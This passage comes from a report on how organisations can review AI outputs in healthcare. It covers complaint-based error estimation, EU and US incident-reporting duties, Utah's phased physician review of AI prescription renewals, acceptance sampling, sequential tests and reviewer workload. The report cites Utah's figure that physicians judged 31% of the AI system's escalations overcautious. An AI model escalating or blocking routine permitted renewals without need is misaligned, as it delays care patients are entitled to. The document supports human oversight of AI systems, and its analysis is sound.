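The calculation assumes that an error caught by a trigger is as likely to lead to a complaint as any other, which is often untrue. A wildly wrong dose, for example, may be easy for both patients and triggers to detect. Suppose people complain about five of the 30 errors that the triggers caught and only one of the 20 they missed. Chapman's estimate of the total is then 35. Since the two channels have found 31 different errors, the hospital would conclude that four remain, when 19 do.

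The opposite bias arises when reviewers correct flagged notes before patients can read them, because hardly anyone then complains about an error that a trigger caught. With one error in the overlap instead of three, the estimate rises to 108, and the triggers seem to miss more errors than they do. One way to avoid this is to run the current triggers on notes from a month before the hospital introduced them, and compare the results with that month's complaints. The hospital must leave out any rule that it wrote because of one of those complaints.

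Some errors have almost no chance of appearing on either list. If a scribe omits a symptom that the patient has forgotten mentioning, no keyword matches and nobody complains. Such errors make the estimate too low, and reviewers cannot tell from the two lists alone that they exist.

A random audit sample avoids the dependence problem because chance decides which notes enter it, but a month's sample contains too few severe errors for a useful overlap. Capture–recapture with complaints takes almost no reviewer time, so it is worth doing as a warning. A small overlap is a reason to look for more errors, unless quick correction of errors explains it, but a large overlap does not show that few errors remain, because both channels may be catching the same obvious ones.

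### Incidents that the law requires organisations to report

Some errors must be reported to a regulator. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's reporting duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. A regulator can connect cases from many hospitals when each hospital has seen only one and would take it for a one-off.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, lists the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect harm counts too, as when a doctor acts on a wrong output. The current text, on the European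 Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to report these incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

In the United States, the rules for medical devices apply, and they cover manufacturers and "user facilities" such as hospitals, but not doctors' offices. The deadlines below for US manufacturers come from the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*) and a professional society's handbook (RAPS, *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*).

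| Who reports | What | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider | Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| EU provider | Death | 10 days |
| EU provider | Critical-infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 2 days |
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days |
| US manufacturer | Event that requires immediate remedial action | 5 working days |
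| US hospital | Death or serious injury related to a device | 10 working days |

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must report deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that have harmed nobody. The EU reporting duty also starts only once harm has occurred. Neither duty therefore covers a severe error that a pharmacist catches before it causes harm, though a US manufacturer that hears of the error may have to report it if the software is a medical device.

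The US rules already apply, but the EU date is less clear. Article 73 took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the reporting duty applies to few systems. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in summer 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on Article 73.

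Many generative tools will fall outside the duty even then. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains that a system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment or its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, including employment, essential services and the administration of justice. A scribe that only drafts notes will often meet neither condition. The duty covers a tool that helps a judge research the law and a bank's credit-scoring system. It does not cover a chatbot that explains the bank's accounts, and it normally does not cover a law firm's drafting assistant.

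For AI systems that are themselves medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because the EU's device rules already cover injuries and deaths. In the US, vendors generally market scribes as documentation software rather than devices, which keeps them outside device reporting. The EU's separate reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models, for which the Commission published a template in November 2025, falls on the model's developer. A hospital that wants to hear about errors other customers have found in its scribe will usually have to require this in its contract with the vendor.

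## When may review be reduced, and when must it start again?

Most organisations start an AI system under close review and want to relax it once the results look good. They need one rule for how much evidence justifies less review, and another for when close review must resume. Utah has written the first kind of rule for several AI systems that renew prescriptions. Through its "regulatory sandbox", the state temporarily waives certain laws so that companies can try out new products.

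### Utah's three phases

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines through an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company. The system asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and checks pharmacy records. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not start a new treatment or change a dose. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review with each successive phase.

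| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% each month |

Physicians still read every decision in phase two, but they can no longer stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase three, they stop reading most decisions.

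Press reports differ from the agreement on how many cases physicians review in phase one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) both give the number as 250 for each class of medicine, whereas the agreement refers to the first 250 patients. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health, so 250 reviews in each would total at least 2,250. With 250 patients in total, physicians would see little more than one case per medicine on average, and perhaps none for a drug that few people take.

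Phase three provides very little evidence while the service is small. Suppose the system renews 200 prescriptions a month and physicians review 10 to 20 of them. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 26% after 10 reviews and 14% after 20. Even after a full year at 20 reviews a month, with no errors in 240 reviews, the upper bound is still 1.2%.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI system, but it sets no pass marks and no conditions for going back from sampling to full review. The state can demand a plan to fix a problem, and it can end the pilot at any time, so a return to full review would depend on officials' judgement.

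### What Legion's pass marks show

A second company, Legion Health, does have numerical pass marks. Its AI system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription goes out and must agree on more than 99%. Monthly random sampling follows.

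The first pass mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and the second at most nine in 1,000. By the exact method, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about 3.6% for four in 250 and about 1.6% for nine in 1,000. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the true rate is below 2% or 1%, respectively. The next table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass, assuming the requests are independent.

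| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% | 5% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% | under 1% |

The first test is weak on its own, since a system with a 2% disagreement rate has a 44% chance of passing it and moving to review after the fact. Together, the tests stop almost every system with a 2% rate and let through almost every system with a 0.5% rate.

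Severe errors are much harder to detect. If 1 in 1,000 renewals contained a severe error, physicians would see none in the first 250 requests about 78% of the time, and none in all 1,250 about 29% of the time. If they found none in all 1,250, the 95% upper confidence bound on the severe-error rate would be 0.24%.

Utah's newer pilots use different review numbers. In one, Nolla Health's AI system prescribes eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' in weekly batches afterwards, and at least 10% a month from then on. If the first 500 reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for creams whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be too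 high for blood thinners.

Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. One of them, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Requiring written approval prevents a company from moving to the next phase just by reaching a set number of patients. But officials still have to decide what results are good enough, preferably before they see them.

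### The first results from Doctronic

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the figures the state released for the pilot's first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overcautious.

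More than one agreement rate can be calculated from these figures. If overcautious escalations count as disagreements, physicians and the AI system agreed in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). The company has publicly claimed 97%. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the pass mark defines which cases count and whether a request for more information is a disagreement. If such requests are disagreements, a system with Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing Legion's first test.

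The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER, a public radio station, reported more data on 22 October 2026, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI system completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI system on safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing results for the state.

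Thirteen cases would be 2.2% of 600 renewals but only 0.6% of 2,317 requests, so the error rate depends on how many cases the physicians reviewed. It is also unclear how many of the 13 could have caused serious harm. The AI system completed at most 26% of requests, far below the 72% in the state's data. The two figures probably measure different things. Many requests may end before the system makes a recommendation, for instance because the medicine is not on the list.

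With fewer than 600 renewals completed in nine months, a 10% sample would include at most seven a month. If all seven were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be 35%.

The pilot appears to have stayed in phase one much longer than a limit of 250 patients would suggest. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians still reviewed every order, although the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The latest evidence, a Hungarian news report from October, is weaker. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) says that a physician still had to approve every recommended renewal.

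### Disagreement is not the same as severe error

A physician who asks for a blood test before approving a renewal disagrees with the AI system, but the renewal might have been harmless, so the state also has each disagreement rated for risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in an update about three months into the pilot, listed the ratings so far as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company supplied the analyses of disagreements, so an outside check would make the ratings more convincing.

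Severe errors can also occur when the physician and the AI system agree. According to TechTarget, physicians judged the renewals using information the AI system had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, both may approve a dose that is now dangerous, and the case counts as an agreement. As with visit notes, reviewers need a source that the AI system did not produce, such as the patient's medical record.

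In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) listed information that a medical record may contain but a pharmacy record lacks, including laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries. It acknowledged that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Still, it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they refused.

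The memorandum mainly argued that a strict requirement could limit access by excluding many adults who have no primary care provider, a group that one estimate puts at about 22% of adults in Utah. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This last point is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own proposals, which would require laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

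A review plan should therefore have physicians record how severe an error is separately from whether they agree with the note. In the hypothetical hospital group, reviewers might object to the wording or completeness of 5% of notes, while only 0.1% contain a severe error. The objections would show up quickly in a sample, and their rate could fall by half without any change in the rate of severe errors.

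### The medical board's request to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. Without reassessment, people may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

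The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician reviewed every renewal during phase one, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI system had to show consistent safety before phase two could begin. They invited the board to review the data with them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes another statement, in which the department attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" about how the pilot works.

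The state's answer is reasonable for phase one, as long as physicians have the information they need. It doesn't settle what evidence would justify phase two, which ends the protection that answer relies on. Officials wrote that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but the agreement sets no numbers for those benchmarks. The board did not name any result that would change its mind.

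Later decisions moved partway towards the board's position. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. According to HealthDay, the state has since dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a physician the board chose oversees its reviews.

### Acceptance sampling with a way back

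Manufacturers have long had formal rules for moving between more and less inspection. The international standard ISO 2859-1 sets out acceptance sampling for a series of batches. The buyer chooses an acceptance quality limit, which is the worst average defect rate that is still tolerable over many batches. The standard's tables then give the sample size and the number of defects allowed.

For a batch of 50,000 and a limit of 0.1%, the usual plan is to inspect 500 items and accept the batch if at most one is defective. In the invented hospital group, where 0.1% of notes contain a severe error, a month's notes would pass about 91% of the time. If the rate rose to 0.5%, they would pass about 29% of the time. When one of the 500 notes has a severe error, the upper bound on the severe-error rate is almost 1%, so a pass does not prove that the rate is below 0.1%. The plan is lenient because it is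 designed to accept good batches nearly every time.

The standard's switching rules are more useful for AI review:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Two batches fail within any five in a row |
| Tightened back to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced inspection | A long run of good batches, steady production and the consent of whoever is responsible |
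| Reduced back to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting batches | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

When the plan allows no defects or only one, reduced inspection requires 15 good batches in a row, and a single bad batch restores normal inspection. After a stop, the supplier has to fix the cause before tightened inspection can resume. Utah's phases include steps towards less review but no rules for returning to more.

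These rules need one change for an AI review plan, because a hospital rarely has clear-cut batches. Each calendar month can count as a batch, but a software update mid-month should start a new one.

### False alarms from monthly tests

A hospital that tests for a higher error rate every month has twelve chances a year to raise a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

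1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Almost half of all years would therefore include an alarm without a cause.

A stricter monthly test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Suppose the invented hospital group reviews 1,000 random notes a month, that these contain one severe error on average, and that reviewers catch every error.

| Severe errors that raise an alarm | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate doubles | Chance if it rises fivefold |
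|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 63% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 21% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 4% | 5% | 56% |

No row works well for a doubled error rate. The best choice depends on what happens after an alarm. Three errors could trigger a meeting and a second look at the cases, while five could halt use of the scribe for high-risk notes.

A monthly test also uses only that month's results, whereas a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines results across months. Each month, the hospital adds the number of severe errors it found to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets any negative total to zero. To detect a rise from one error a month to two, the best allowance is about 1.44. The total then tends to fall while the error rate is unchanged and to climb once the rate doubles. Two or three slightly bad months in a row can raise an alarm even if no single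 month would. The hospital can set the alarm level by simulating years in which the error rate stays the same and counting the false alarms.

### Tests that expect repeated looks

Sequential tests let an organisation check the results after every review and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. It keeps a running score of whether the results better fit an acceptable error rate or an unacceptable one.

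Suppose the hospital wants to tell a severe error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, with about a 5% risk of a wrong decision in either case. The score starts at zero and changes with each note:

- a severe error adds ln(0.003/0.001), or about 1.10
- a clean note adds ln(0.997/0.999), or about −0.002

If the score falls to −2.94, the hospital accepts the lower error rate and can reduce review. If the score rises to +2.94, the hospital treats the error rate as too high. These limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05). With no errors, the score reaches the lower limit after about 1,470 notes, and each error adds about 550 clean notes to that number. Three errors within the first 170 notes would push the score past the upper limit.

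If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 3,000 notes on average. A test with a fixed sample size and the same risks needs about 5,200. The first test needs fewer on average because it stops early when the answer is clear, so a borderline system can take longer than average. The hospital has to choose both rates and both risks before it starts.

After about three months at 1,000 reviews a month, the group could drop to 250. A rule that returned it to 1,000 after any severe error would apply in 22% of months even if the severe error rate stayed at 0.1%. A rule that required two severe errors in the same month would apply about once every three years at that rate. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the two-error rule would apply in 36% of months, so returning to 1,000 reviews would take about three months on average. A single severe error should still be investigated.

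Organisations often want to publish an upper bound on the error rate instead of choosing between two rates. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for one sample of a planned size. It is no longer valid if a hospital checks it every month and announces success at the most favourable moment. For example, suppose a system has a severe error rate of 0.1% and the hospital reviews 250 outputs a month. The chance that any given twelve months will be clean, with no severe errors found, is 5%. But if the hospital waits for any twelve clean months in a row, it has almost a 50% chance of seeing them within five years.

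A bound that is valid at every look avoids this problem. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the next note will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make money. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the money reaches that level, the hospital can rule out a rate of 0.1% or higher at 95% confidence, no matter how often it has looked.

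The betting strategy determines how many reviews this takes. A gambler who risks everything on each note needs 2,995 clean notes, as in the zero-error test, but loses all the money at the first error. One who loses half the money with each error can continue, but needs about 5,990 clean notes. A gambler who divides the money equally between these two strategies needs about 3,530 notes if all are clean, and about 8,760 if one contains an error. A fixed plan that allows one error needs about 4,740. In exchange for the extra reviews, reviewers can stop at any time. Gao and colleagues' adaptive auditing method uses intervals of this kind.

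### Adding up the months

Pooling reviews across months makes a strict bound possible without a large monthly sample. If reviewers read 250 random notes a month for a year and find no severe errors, the 3,000 reviews together give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of severe errors. One month's reviews alone would give an upper bound of only 1.2%.

The 0.1% bound applies to the hospital's current notes only if neither the AI system nor its use changed during the year. If the vendor installed a new model after nine months, only the 750 reviews from the last three months apply to it, so the bound is 0.4%. If the update came just before the twelfth month, the bound is back at 1.2%.

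Suppose the update raised the severe error rate from zero to 0.5%, five times the limit. Reviewers would still have a 29% chance of finding no severe errors in the last month's 250 notes. In that case, the year's reviews would show no severe errors, and the hospital might reduce review just as the system became worse.

Results from Utah's pilot are hard to pool for the same reason. The drug list changed, and the May proposals would also change the questions for some medicines and the records available to the AI system. The agreement also provides for regular updates to clinical rules and for training on patient outcomes. These changes may well make renewals safer, but physicians' agreement with the system in February is weak evidence about a different version in October, especially for the drugs whose rules changed.

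An organisation can record the system version with every output and report two bounds, one for the whole year and one for the current version. This is better than freezing the system for a year, which would delay corrections. The whole-year bound describes the average quality of past notes, but decisions about future review should use the bound for the current version. If an update affects only one group of outputs, such as those in a newly added language, the hospital can still pool the others across versions.

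### What should restart intensive review

The plan should state from the beginning when review must start again, because a manager who has just promised savings from reducing review will be reluctant to increase it again. The plan should also name someone who can order a restart without the vendor's consent.

| Change | Why the earlier results no longer suffice | What to review intensively |
|---|---|---|
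| New model version, prompt or clinical rules | The system may make different errors | All outputs |
| New drug, task, language or patient group | Earlier samples contained no such cases | The new group |
| Looser rules for passing cases to an expert | The system now handles harder cases alone | Cases that experts used to receive |
| A data source fails or changes | The system decides with different information | Outputs that depend on the source |
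| Users check drafts less carefully | More errors survive into the final version | Signed outputs |
| A severe error whose cause could recur | The same cause may affect other cases | Past and new outputs exposed to the cause |
| An alarm from the sample, complaints or professionals' queries | The error rate may have risen | All outputs, until the cause is clear |

Phase one should begin again for any cases that a looser rule stops escalating, even if the change is meant to improve efficiency. In the state's five-month data, physicians judged 31% of escalations overcautious, or about 9% of all cases. The state has said that reducing these would eventually improve access, though it is in no hurry. But the AI system can't identify in advance which escalations a physician will consider unnecessary, so a looser rule would probably also let through some of the 69% that needed a physician.

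If the hospital changes its reviewers or its definition of "severe", both the old and the new reviewers should judge some of the same notes before it compares results from different months.

Restarting review can mean different things at different volumes. Doctronic's physicians could approve every renewal again, since the service completes fewer than 70 a month. The invented hospital group could not have second experts read all 50,000 notes before anyone uses them. Instead, it could return to 1,000 random reviews a month, have experts read high-risk notes before signing, or go back to the previous version of the scribe until it knows more.

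For a planned update, reviewers can do part of the review before release. The hospital runs the old and new versions on the same stored recordings, and software lists the notes in which a drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis differs. Reviewers check those notes against the recordings, along with a random sample of notes that show no difference, because both versions may share an error or the software may miss a difference. Reviewers need far fewer readings to find new mistakes this way than they would with two separate samples. The hospital can't learn from this comparison how clinicians will edit the new drafts, so the count of clean reviews for the new version starts at zero on the day it goes live.

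## How much reviewer time does a plan take, and what do published programmes do?

The workload of a review plan depends on how many readings it requires and how many minutes each one takes:

hours = [(random reviews + flagged reviews + complaint reviews) × t₁ + second reviews × t₂ + adjudications × t₃] / 60

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the minutes per reading. If every reading takes ten minutes, the 2,995 random reviews that can rule out a severe error rate of 0.1% take 499 hours. That would occupy three full-time reviewers for a month, at about 170 hours each.

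Second reviews can add very little reviewer time or double the total. If reviewers wrongly report 0.5% of good notes, a second expert has to check about 17 notes, which takes three hours. If two experts independently read every note, the plan takes about 1,000 hours, plus a few more for a third expert to settle disagreements.

### How long one review takes

Ten minutes per review matches the average in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), where clinicians scored AI-generated summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine qualities. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) timed six physicians as they judged short answers to patients' questions. The next table applies these and two other times to 2,995 reviews.

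| Task | Time per item | Hours for 2,995 items |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the UC Davis form about one's own visit | 38 seconds (median) | 32 |
| Judging a short answer as a whole | 239 seconds | 199 |
| Judging up to six of its sentences separately | 460 seconds | 383 |
| Scoring a summary of several visits | about 600 seconds | 499 |
| Searching a hospital record with IHI's trigger tool | at most 20 minutes | at most 998 |

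The 38 seconds cover only the time physicians took to enter a verdict after seeing the patient themselves. An outside reviewer needs at least 15 minutes to listen to a 15-minute recording at normal speed. Ten minutes is plausible for a reviewer who works from a transcript, but too short for one who listens to most consultations in full.

Reading only part of each output doesn't save reviewer time when the goal is to find rare severe errors. Bologna and colleagues found that judging three sentences per answer instead of six gave similar ratings and took about as long as judging the whole answer once, so partial reading works for measuring average quality. But if one of an answer's six sentences contains a severe error, a reviewer who reads three has a 50% chance of seeing it. The hospital would then need to half-read about 5,990 outputs to match 2,995 full reads, which cancels the saving.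 Partial reading can also miss omissions, which may not show up in any single sentence.

Automated review is much cheaper. In the experiment by Croxford and colleagues, a small OpenAI model scored a summary in 22 seconds for about five cents, so 50,000 summaries would cost about $2,500. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' scores, but the test set had only 40 summaries, and a model can agree with clinicians on quality scores and still miss rare severe errors. People would also have to review the summaries it flagged. The LLM grader in the earlier invented example flagged 540 notes, which would take 90 hours to read.

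Expert review can scale if experts read a random sample, because the sample hardly has to grow with the number of outputs. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which proposes automated checks of clinical summaries, describes expert review as "unscalable" for continuous quality assurance, which is true of reading every output.

### When some outputs take longer

Neyman allocation assumes that every review takes the same time. If reviews in stratum h take c_h minutes, the most precise estimate for a fixed number of hours comes from

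n_h ∝ N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)) / √c_h

The argument is the same as for the square-root rule, except that the gain in precision has to be equal across strata per minute instead of per review. The gain per minute is proportional to N_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h² c_h), and setting this equal for all strata gives the formula.

In the invented hospital group, suppose a high-risk note takes 20 minutes to review and any other note takes five. Because high-risk notes take four times as long, the ratio of high-risk notes to others should be half what Neyman allocation gives. With 170 hours, reviewers would read about 291 high-risk notes and 876 others, and the standard error would be 0.069 percentage points. If the group ignored the difference in review time and kept the 40/60 Neyman split, reviewers would read about 370 high-risk notes and 560 others in the same 170 hours, and the standard error would be 0.073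 points.

The gain is equivalent to about 12% more reviewer time. That is modest for a fourfold difference in reading time per note, so rough estimates of the minutes are good enough. The rule applies only when the goal is estimation. Reviewers who want to find errors should still prefer high-risk notes, which yield nine times as many severe errors per minute of reading, even at 20 minutes each.

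### A month with 170 hours

With one full-time post and ten minutes per reading, the invented group can do 1,020 readings a month. Its triggers flag 2,000 notes, which would take 333 hours to read, so the group has to choose among them. Under the plan below, reviewers read the notes flagged by the two rules with the highest share of correct flags, which check for out-of-range doses and left–right mismatches. The plan assumes 30 complaints a month, six of them about severe errors, and reviewers who miss nothing.

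| Part of the plan | Readings | Hours | Severe errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all notes | 240 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Random sample of high-risk notes | 150 | 25 | 1.2 |
| All flags from two rules | 550 | 91.7 | 15 |
| Complaints | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Second reviews and adjudication | 50 | 8.3 | – |

The random sample is the only part of the plan in which any note can be selected, including notes with errors that nobody foresaw. It takes 167 reviewer hours per severe error found, compared with about six for the two trigger rules. If reviewers find no severe errors in the sample, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 1.2% for the month. After a year of such months with an unchanged system, the bound falls to just over 0.1%.

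The high-risk sample shows how common severe errors are in the notes where the group expects most of them, but it doesn't cover the other 45,000 notes. Combining the two random samples with the correct weights reduces the standard error of the estimated monthly total from about 100 notes, with the first sample alone, to about 57.

Almost all the errors that the group can correct come from the triggers and complaints, but these can't be used to estimate the error rate. Even if no error were found twice, the plan would find only about 22 of the 50 errors. Another 15 are among the 1,450 flags from the other two rules, which would take 242 hours to read in full. A shorter check may be enough for some of these flags. If a nurse can compare a flagged drug with the chart in two minutes, the 900 flags for drugs missing from the chart would take 30 hours instead of 150, but the nurse would check only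 the marked passage.

A board that wanted the lowest upper bound could spend all 170 hours on random notes. A clean sample of 1,020 would give a bound of 0.29%, but reviewers would find about one severe error a month. If they spent the same hours on flagged notes, they would find about 21 but learn nothing about the 48,000 notes that no trigger flagged.

### What published programmes review

In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 volunteer physicians to rate ten of their own drafts on each of two days, which would have produced 620 ratings. They received 356, which is 4.7% of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Most physicians rated fewer drafts than asked, despite repeated reminders.

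Physicians judged that 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If the drafts had been a simple random sample, the 95% interval would be 3.2% to 8.2%, or roughly 240 to 620 of all the pilot's notes. The real uncertainty is larger because the physicians volunteered, rated different numbers of notes and judged severity for themselves.

This rate is about 50 times the invented group's 0.1%, partly because the physicians' definition was broad. One error they rated as serious was a draft wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes. If 5.3% of drafts contain such errors, a random sample of 55 has a 95% chance of including at least one, so a small pilot is enough to reveal errors this common.

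Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, relied on user feedback. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a ten-week pilot in 2024 with 63,000 patient encounters. Clinicians gave star ratings for 14% of the encounters and returned 1,252 questionnaires based on PDQI-9, and two staff members read more than 3,600 written comments. Greene does not describe a random sample. The organisation does not keep the audio, so a later reviewer could check a note only against the transcript.

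The closest example of an audit plan is the protocol for a trial of AI-HEALS, a chatbot that answers questions from patients in Beijing who have had a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. Researchers read every conversation log daily (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*). Each week, two clinical experts independently review a random 20% of the responses, and a senior clinician settles disagreements. The chatbot has no automatic keyword alerts, so if it gives dangerous advice in the evening, staff may not see it until the next day.

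The protocol also suspends the question-and-answer function after one critical error, such as advice to stop a heart medicine, or if more than 5% of spot-checked answers are inaccurate or inappropriate. Only 43 patients have access, and each is expected to ask at least one question a week. At that minimum, the weekly 20% sample would contain about nine answers, so a single bad one would be 11% of the sample and exceed the limit.

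At the same level of use, the chatbot would give 516 answers over the 12 weeks, and the experts would review about 103 of them. At this volume, they could read all of each day's answers. If the invented hospital group had two experts read 20% of its notes, it would need 3,333 hours of reviewer time a month, or about 20 full-time reviewers.

Other published reviews are small too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports on 494 notes that clinicians audited themselves. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial that compared only 18 pairs of notes because of practical constraints. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, drew a stratified sample of 200 notes across 33 specialties. They included only notes that clinicians had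 edited, which suited their question but left out drafts signed unchanged.

The last column of the next table shows the upper bound that each sample size would support if the sample were random and contained no severe errors. Most of these samples do not meet those conditions.

| Programme or study | Outputs reviewed | Who or what selected them | Bound for a clean random sample of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
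| UC Davis | 356 | Volunteers rated their own drafts | 0.84% |
| Kaiser Permanente questionnaires | 1,252 | Users who responded | 0.24% |
| AI-HEALS expert review | about 103 at minimum use | Random 20% each week | 2.9% |
| Self-audited scribe notes | 494 | Clinicians rated their own notes | 0.60% |
| UC Irvine | 200 | Researchers, from edited notes in each specialty | 1.5% |
| Paired-note trial | 18 pairs | Researchers, before the trial began | 15% |

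None of these samples is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1%. AI-HEALS is the only programme in the table with an ongoing random sample. Its sample size, like that of Utah's 5–10% monthly review, is a percentage of output rather than chosen to support a particular bound.

### Whether the rules set a sample size

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but Article 72 sets no number of outputs to review.

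The Act's original text, reproduced in *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July law that amended the Act, made the requirements more flexible. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the template suggests sample sizes, providers will be free to choose others.

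It is also unclear when the duty begins to matter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable to high-risk systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But as with Article 73, few systems can be subject to the duty before the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

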